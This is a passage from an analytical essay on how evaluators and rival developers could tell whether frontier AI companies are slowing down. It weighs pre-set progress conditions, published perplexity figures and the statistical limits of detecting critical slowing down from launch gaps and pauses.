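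Anthropic's delay is a better opportunity because it is still under way. The company could tell its evaluators now what would count as satisfactory progress by January, and the evaluators could then report whether it met that standard. Without such a record, the company can always say it is satisfied. Companies would also have an incentive to set easy conditions if an indicator were based on them, so the evaluators would need to judge the conditions as well as the result.

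A common measure of capability would help with all of this. OpenAI proposes perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text, and has promised to publish its progress. The logarithmic version, where lower is better, fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4. If every developer published comparable figures, each could see whether the others were holding back, which would shorten the detection delay that Fudenberg and Koh found so important. The figures aren't comparable now. OpenAI calculates its figures on internal code that outsiders cannot inspect, and improvements made after pretraining may not show up in them.

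### Too few developers and too little time

None of these indicators is suitable for detecting critical slowing down. An even chance of noticing that variance has doubled requires 50 independent readings, which would take more than eight years to collect if a developer launches a frontier model every two months.

Adding developers provides limited extra information, because they respond to the same news and buy chips from the same suppliers. If the launch gaps of three developers have a correlation of 0.7 with one another, the three provide only about one and a half times as much information about variance as a single developer. Even with all three, the wait is still more than five years.

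Daily records of computing use or staffing would shorten the wait, but if the effects of a disturbance fade over about two weeks, collecting 50 independent readings would still take almost two years. Conditions would also have to stay fairly steady for about a year at a time, and in 2026 they changed within months.

An analyst also cannot treat the lengths of pauses as recovery times. OpenAI paused for two weeks in August and 11 days in September, but it chose those lengths according to the repairs it thought necessary, and a three-day difference between two readings could have many causes. The shorter second pause therefore does not show that the company was recovering faster. There is also only one AI industry, so nobody can compare its record with those of similar races that stayed calm.
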